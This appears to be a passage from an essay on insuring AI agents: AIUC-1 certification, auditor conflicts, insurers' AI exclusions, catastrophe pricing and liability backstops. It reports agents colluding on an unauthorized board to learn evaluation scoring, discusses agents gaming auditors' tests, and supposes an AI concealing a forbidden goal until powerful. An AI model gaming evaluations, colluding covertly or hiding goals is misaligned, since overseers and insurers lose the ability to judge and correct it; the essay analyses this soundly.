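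AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, relies on this kind of testing. According to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, a system goes through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other difficult situations. These tests should catch common failures but could easily miss rare ones. If an agent passed 5,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.06% (the upper 95% confidence limit), or about 600 failures in a million similar attempts.

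The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use. METR, the evaluator where Dattani used to work, investigated the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

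An agent that knows how its auditor scores a test may do whatever scores well, even if it would behave differently with a customer. The insurer would then charge a low premium for a dangerous agent. METR studied one incident, so we can't assume that ordinary customer-service agents do this. But their developers face a similar temptation, because they can train an agent to pass a familiar set of tests without making it much safer.

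Auditors can make this harder by changing their tests and watching what agents do after release. AIUC-1 requires outside testing every quarter, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a more intrusive plan from Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that has raised $10 million. Harbor wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block its bad decisions before they take effect and back the remaining risk with its own money.

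### Auditors have to be independent

An auditor might find a problem and still have reasons to overlook it. Kvist's warning about Moody's applies to any auditor that depends on the companies it judges. For this reason, the law professor Gabriel Weil, writing for AI Frontiers, opposes letting AI developers choose their own verifiers. He doubts that licensing would solve the problem. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but it would need enough expertise to spot the leniency, and private verifiers were meant to make up for its lack of expertise.

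People trust the Underwriters Laboratories label even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil explains that the people who buy an appliance are usually the people it might hurt, so they want an honest label. But much of the danger from advanced AI falls on people who never bought it. He would therefore have an insurer choose the evaluator, so that the evaluator answers to a client that loses money if the evaluation is wrong.

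AIUC only partly fits this description. It writes the standard, arranges the audits and sells the insurance, but other insurers back its policies. If they carry the whole loss, AIUC earns money by approving an agent and pays nothing when the agent fails, which is close to Moody's position. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, describes Moody's ratings as one of the models for AIUC-1.

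Insurers could still stop backing AIUC's policies after a run of bad claims, but bearing a share of each loss would give AIUC a more immediate reason to be strict. Suppose AIUC keeps $15,000 of a $100,000 premium and the insured agent then causes a $1 million loss. AIUC is still $15,000 ahead if it bears none of the loss, but $85,000 behind if it bears 10%. The share it bears under its actual contracts therefore matters to anyone relying on an AIUC certificate.

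Outside firms, including Schellman and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026), also assess companies against AIUC-1. Sensiba announced its accreditation in November. In October, AIUC and the AICPA, a professional body for American accountants, launched a joint certification for the business risks of AI (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The assessors have professional reputations to protect, which should help. But if companies choose and pay their own assessors, as they usually do for business certificates, Weil's objection still applies. AIUC has another possible conflict of interest, because its investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models power many AI agents.

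### AIUC's standard and its first policies

AIUC-1 contains more than 50 safeguards in six areas: data privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification lasts a year. The consortium that developed the standard includes large companies that use or sell AI agents, such as Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle.

In February 2026 ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Businesses use its platform to run more than three million voice agents for work such as customer support and sales. According to TBPN Digest, the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact.

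The announcement shows that insurers were willing to cover this risk, but whether the policy makes ElevenLabs more careful depends on its terms. If the premium falls when the agents do better in their quarterly tests, or if ElevenLabs pays the first part of each loss, it has a reason to keep improving the agents. If the premium is flat and the policy covers almost all losses, the worked example suggests that ElevenLabs could become less careful. The limit and exclusions also affect its incentives, because ElevenLabs would bear any loss that is above the limit or excluded.

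The coding platform Lovable followed in August, with certification that came with underwriting from the Lloyd's insurance market in London. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reported that Lovable was targeting procurement, which is how large companies choose their suppliers. This supports the founders' claim that customers will push AI companies towards audits. Coding agents also involve larger risks than most chatbots. According to Neely, AIUC's premise is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage, four times the maximum cover AIUC advertised at its launch.

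AIUC's reported $40 million in funding suggests that investors expect many more such customers. It isn't evidence that the product prevents accidents.

### Insurers that leave AI out

Most companies that use AI agents have not bought special insurance for them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an AIUC study that GovAI also features, supports Kvist's point that insurers mostly haven't charged for the risk from AI agents. Rosanes writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies, and notes that the study's co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

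Many insurers are now preparing to remove AI from those policies. CSIS counts more than 60 that filed for exclusions in 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among those seeking approval, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. States approved 80% of insurers' requests, but that figure doesn't measure how many businesses have lost cover.

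*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that insurers can add to their policies. The broadest excludes from general liability cover any injury, property damage or harm such as defamation that generative AI causes. Another excludes only defamation and similar harms, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work. The insurer W. R. Berkley has proposed a broader exclusion for claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*.

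Some exclusions took effect in January 2026, but insurers may hold others in reserve. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its proposed exclusions immediately. Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* explains that a filing lets an insurer introduce the exclusion at a later renewal, possibly with little warning. Jergler reports that it may not be clear until those renewals how widely insurers use the new clauses.

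Trout's model suggests that excluding AI from coverage could make some companies more careful. A conventional policy that covers AI without charging for it works like the flat premium in the example, because the company pays the same whether or not it buys the safeguard. If the insurer excludes AI, a company that is fully liable and able to pay would again have a reason to buy the safeguard. But the insurer then has no reason to inspect the agent or fund better tests, and a victim may get nothing if the company can't pay.

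Exclusions also create demand for affirmative cover, which is insurance that explicitly includes AI. PYMNTS reports stand-alone policies with limits from $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI before it will insure them, according to CSIS. Such questions could encourage better habits, but insurers may learn no more from the answers than they did from cyber insurance questionnaires.

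*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI agents are becoming harder to insure because their abilities seem to be improving faster than their reliability. It proposes eight kinds of infrastructure: incident data, catastrophe models, standards, contract design, risk selection, pricing, monitoring and claims management. Of these, AIUC-1 supplies a standard and some monitoring. Incident data would be most useful for testing AIUC's claims, because there appear to be no published figures linking its certificates to fewer incidents or lower premiums. Researchers would need to follow similar agents before and after certification, because careful companies may be more likely to seek it, which would bias a simple comparison of certified and uncertified agents. They would also need to count the failures that never became insurance claims.

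## How much of an AI catastrophe can be insured?

AIUC's founders want insurers to start by covering small AI accidents and work up to catastrophic losses, meaning rare losses of more than about $100 million from a single event. Insurers struggle to cover catastrophic losses because they have no past claims to price from, one faulty model could hurt thousands of their customers at once, and the claims could exceed all the money they have. Better tests would help insurers set prices but wouldn't give them more money to pay claims.

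### Pricing without past losses

Trout compares how well insurers have priced disasters that had hardly ever happened. His best case is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of companies that covers American reactors, employs nuclear engineers, inspects each plant and charges more if it finds problems. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had put the figure at once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

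The insurers' figure now looks too high, at least for later plants. American reactors have run for a combined 3,000 years or more since 1992 without another such accident. The insurers' rate implied about eight over that time. But an insurer that overestimates a danger can stay in business, especially if the law requires its customers to buy insurance.

Insuring terrorism went much worse. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply, and the premium per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

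Life insurers had modelled pandemics for years and coped fairly well with COVID-19. But insurers that compensate businesses for lost income took heavy losses, because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and because courts rejected some of the exclusions they thought protected them.

Trout concludes that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have thought of it, even if they are unsure how likely it is, but fail badly when they haven't. He therefore wants AI insurers to search systematically for new threats. This would help, but even a well-known danger can be very hard to price. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion AI accident at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the expected yearly loss is $10 million by the first estimate and $100,000 by the second. Even extensive laboratory testing of an AI model is unlikely to settle which expert is right.

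Insurers respond to this uncertainty by charging a lot. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a leading AI developer would cost 6–10% of the policy limit each year, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At 10%, the insurer would break even if it paid out the full limit once a decade. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

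### Losses that arrive together

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, $20 million will cover the claims in more than 99% of years. But if the customers all use the same AI model and the losses happen only when it fails for everyone at once, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer now needs 50 times as much money to cover a bad year.

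CSIS argues that no insurer has yet priced this risk credibly. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims from otherwise unrelated businesses. Reinsurance usually spreads losses between regions and industries, but this works poorly if they all use the same model. CSIS therefore thinks AI risk looks more like terrorism or a pandemic than like ordinary accidents.

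An insurer can limit its risk by capping what it will pay for any one model's failures, or by seeking customers that use different models. Neither makes the models safer, and a cap leaves customers to bear any loss above it.

### More than insurers can pay

Anthropic filed a prospectus for its planned share sale on 26 October 2026. In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

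In a prospectus, companies list every risk they can think of, partly because investors may sue over one they left out. The warning in Anthropic's IPO filing is therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence that Anthropic does not expect insurance to pay for one. Insurance did not fully pay for a much smaller loss, the company's copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, CSIS notes.

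American property and liability insurers together held roughly $1.1 trillion of capital at the end of 2024, but they also need that money to pay claims on the homes, cars and businesses they insure. A $500 billion claim would use up nearly half of it.

### When a developer can't pay for the harm

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause, which leaves it with too little reason to prevent that harm. Suppose an AI developer has $20 billion in assets and runs a 0.1% yearly risk of causing $500 billion of harm. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year would halve the risk. Society's expected loss would fall from $500 million a year to $250 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the developer can't lose more than its $20 billion. Its expected loss would fall only from $20 million a year to $10 million, so it won't spend the money.

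Insurance adds to the amount the developer has at stake. If the premium follows the risk exactly, the developer also saves money by making its insurer's losses less likely. The table leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.

| Amount at stake | Developer's yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Its own $20 billion | $10 million |
| $20 billion plus $2 billion of cover | $11 million |
| $20 billion plus $25 billion of cover | $22.5 million |
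| The full $500 billion | $250 million |

"Underwriting Superintelligence" suggests $25 billion of cover for foundation models. With that cover, the developer in this example would not buy the $100 million safeguard, but would buy any equally effective one that cost less than $22.5 million a year. The $100 million safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer and its insurer together had at least $200 billion at stake.

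Some real developers are much richer than this one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. The safeguard would save a developer with that much to lose about $65 million a year, which is closer to justifying its cost but still not enough. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, so if it went bankrupt, victims might have to compete with its suppliers for the money. But shareholders would lose the value of the business as well as its cash, which gives them another reason to want the safeguard.

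An insurer could also refuse to cover the developer unless it adopts the safeguard. If cover is voluntary, the developer will probably go uninsured, because the safeguard costs it $77.5 million a year more than it saves. If the law requires cover and only one insurer sells it, the developer must comply or shut down. The insurer has some reason to insist, since the safeguard cuts its expected claims by $12.5 million a year at the developer's expense. But the insurer pays at most $25 billion, so it has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $25 billion or $500 billion.

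Trout thinks a high enough limit would largely solve this, because companies probably don't take many more precautions once the possible loss is enormous. That is plausible if the precautions that prevent a $25 billion accident also prevent a $500 billion one, but less so for expensive precautions that matter only in the worst cases.

### What nuclear insurance actually covers

The founders' main precedent for insuring catastrophes is the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957. It encouraged private investment in nuclear power by limiting how much a plant's owner would have to pay the public after an accident, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). At the time, insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for each plant. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the Act limited total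 liability to $560 million. NRC rules have kept that limit for small reactors.

In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share for large reactors with payments from the operators. Each must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all 95 covered reactors can owe up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). An earlier edition of that report mentions a possible 5% surcharge on these payments, which would bring the total to just over $16 billion, the figure the NRC gives.

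Insurers cover about 3% of the $16 billion available for a nuclear accident. Reactor operators would owe the rest only after an accident, and they could pay it over several years. Under an earlier version of the rules, operators owed up to $121 million per reactor but no more than $19 million per reactor in any one year, so victims could have waited more than six years for the full amount.

Nuclear insurers now cover $500 million at a plant, which after inflation is less than the $60 million they covered almost 70 years ago. The person who posted the essay on Hacker News wanted private markets to cover $10 billion, 20 times as much as nuclear insurers do today.

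Private insurance paid for only part of the Three Mile Island cleanup, although the essay also says it covered the cleanup fully. Cleaning up the damaged reactor took until the 1990s and cost about $1 billion. Property insurance paid only about $300 million of that, and the owner, its customers, other utilities, and state and federal governments paid the rest. Insurance did cover the public's claims, including evacuated families' living expenses and lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. Insurers spent about $71 million on liability claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of cover, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*.

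A worse accident could easily cost more than the $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, almost $190 billion at the time. If an American accident used up the operators' payments, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

### Harm that nobody can compensate

In a Hacker News debate in July 2025, one critic asked readers to imagine insuring against a collapse of the financial system. The critic argued that nobody could estimate the damage or the chance of an event that had never happened, and that insurance might encourage companies to take bigger risks. The critic also thought insuring against human extinction made no more sense than insuring against losing at Russian roulette.

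The poster, apparently writing on the founders' behalf, replied that someone always carries the risk and that private insurers would have a reason to manage it. Insurers could leave part of each loss with the developer and use simulations and attacks on AI systems to help set prices. The poster agreed with the critic about existential losses such as extinction, after which compensation means nothing. But the poster argued that insurers could still cover smaller catastrophes, and that the audits and standards they enforced would reduce many existential risks too.

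The critic was right that the mechanism fails for extinction. Insurers have a financial reason to prevent losses they would have to pay for, but nobody would survive extinction to make a claim. The argument therefore depends on whether the work that prevents insurable accidents also prevents the worst ones.

Insuring against smaller accidents should sometimes reduce the risk of a catastrophe too. If an agent escaped from a test, the barriers an insurer would then demand would also make it harder for a more dangerous agent to escape. Investigating small accidents can also train people and build tools that would be useful in a larger one.

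But a good record on small accidents can mislead people about the risk of large ones. In 2005 a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled with fuel, and the resulting explosion killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were also safe from explosions. Measures that prevent falls and cuts do little to prevent a tower from overfilling.

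AI could produce an even more misleading record. Suppose a system has a goal its developers would never allow, and can behave well until it is powerful enough to achieve it. It would not cause the small accidents that an insurer could learn from. Each year without a claim would make it look safer, and its premium might fall as the danger grew. An insurer could still pay for research into detecting hidden goals, but its claims records would give it no reason to do so.

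Deliberate misuse is also difficult to insure against. A developer can make its model refuse to help with weapons, and safeguards that stop amateurs might also slow down experts. But someone planning a mass killing will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, which could be stolen or freely downloadable, with no insured company behind it. Courts may also hold the attacker liable instead of the developer, and then the developer's liability insurer pays nothing. Trout accepts that insurers face significant extra difficulties with crime and intentional misuse.

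### Ways to fill the gap

Trout proposes a narrow legal mandate. Only the few companies developing the most advanced models would have to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophes. Their policies would have to pay at least about $2 billion and could not exclude dangers such as biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. The developers could not use a captive, an insurer owned by its customer, because that would leave the risk with them. Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual and have the government threaten to make existing insurers offer the cover together if they refused.

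By itself, $2 billion of cover would add only $1 million a year to the saving in the example. Trout expects most of the benefit to come from having one specialised insurer study these risks, with engineers on loan from the developers.

But a mutual's owners would have to pay for whatever it required. If they counted only the harm they could be made to pay for, they would vote against the $100 million safeguard. They might vote for it if they feared that one company's disaster would bring down the whole industry. In the example, the safeguard would pay for itself if the catastrophe also cost the members $155 billion in lost business, which is possible for companies of this size. Trout also warns that a monopoly insurer could save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low, because courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. This is another reason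 he would not require victims to prove negligence.

A federal backstop would mainly help victims. CSIS wants Congress to prepare one in stages, modelled on Price-Anderson, for AI losses too large and too closely connected for private insurers to cover. It also wants a national database of AI incidents, because the backstop would need that data too. If the government paid for everything above what the developer and its insurer could afford, the developer would have no more reason to buy the safeguard than before. If the government paid for everything above $10 billion without charge, the uninsured developer in the example would have $10 billion at stake instead of $20 billion, and its saving from the safeguard would fall from $10 million to $5 million.

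The government could avoid this by basing the backstop's fee on risk. With $20 billion of assets and $25 billion of private cover, the developer would need a backstop for the other $455 billion. A fair fee would be $455 million a year without the safeguard and $227.5 million with it. Adding that $227.5 million reduction to the $22.5 million from the table would bring the developer's saving to $250 million, the same as society's gain. But the government would have to estimate the same tiny probabilities that insurers struggle to estimate, while developers lobbied for a lower fee. The US government charges nothing in advance for the terrorism insurance backstop it created in 2002.

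Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wants insurers to choose AI evaluators, has proposed using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. When a developer caused a smaller accident, a court would also make it pay for the uninsurable risk it had taken. Suppose the developer's carelessness also creates a 10% yearly chance of a smaller accident that victims can sue over. If the catastrophe happened, the developer could pay only $20 billion of the $500 billion, which leaves an expected $480 million a year that nobody would collect. Punitive damages of $4.8 billion for each smaller accident would cost the developer the same amount on average. If the safeguard halved the chance of both kinds of accident, it would save the developer $250 million a year, so the developer would want to buy it.

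Weil's proposal is the only one of these that makes a developer pay for extinction risk before extinction happens. But a court could award the damages only after a smaller accident. If the chance of such an accident were 1% instead of 10%, the award would have to be $48 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. The court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that hadn't occurred. And in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, so the proposal would probably need new legislation where the actual harm was small.

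Direct regulation avoids the problem of who can pay. A government can require the developer to buy the $100 million safeguard before releasing its model, even if the developer couldn't pay any damages. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules have the advantage over lawsuits when companies can't pay for the harm they might do, while lawsuits have the advantage when companies know much more about the danger than officials do. Both conditions apply to advanced AI. One critic on Hacker News noted that governments ban biological weapons research rather than trying to price it.

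Regulators would still need to know which safeguards work, and Trout points out that almost all the expertise is inside the AI companies. Insurers' inspectors could help identify effective safeguards, and the government could then make the best ones compulsory. But Trout recognises that successful private regulation could discourage the government from building its own expertise, which it would need most for the risks that insurers can't cover.
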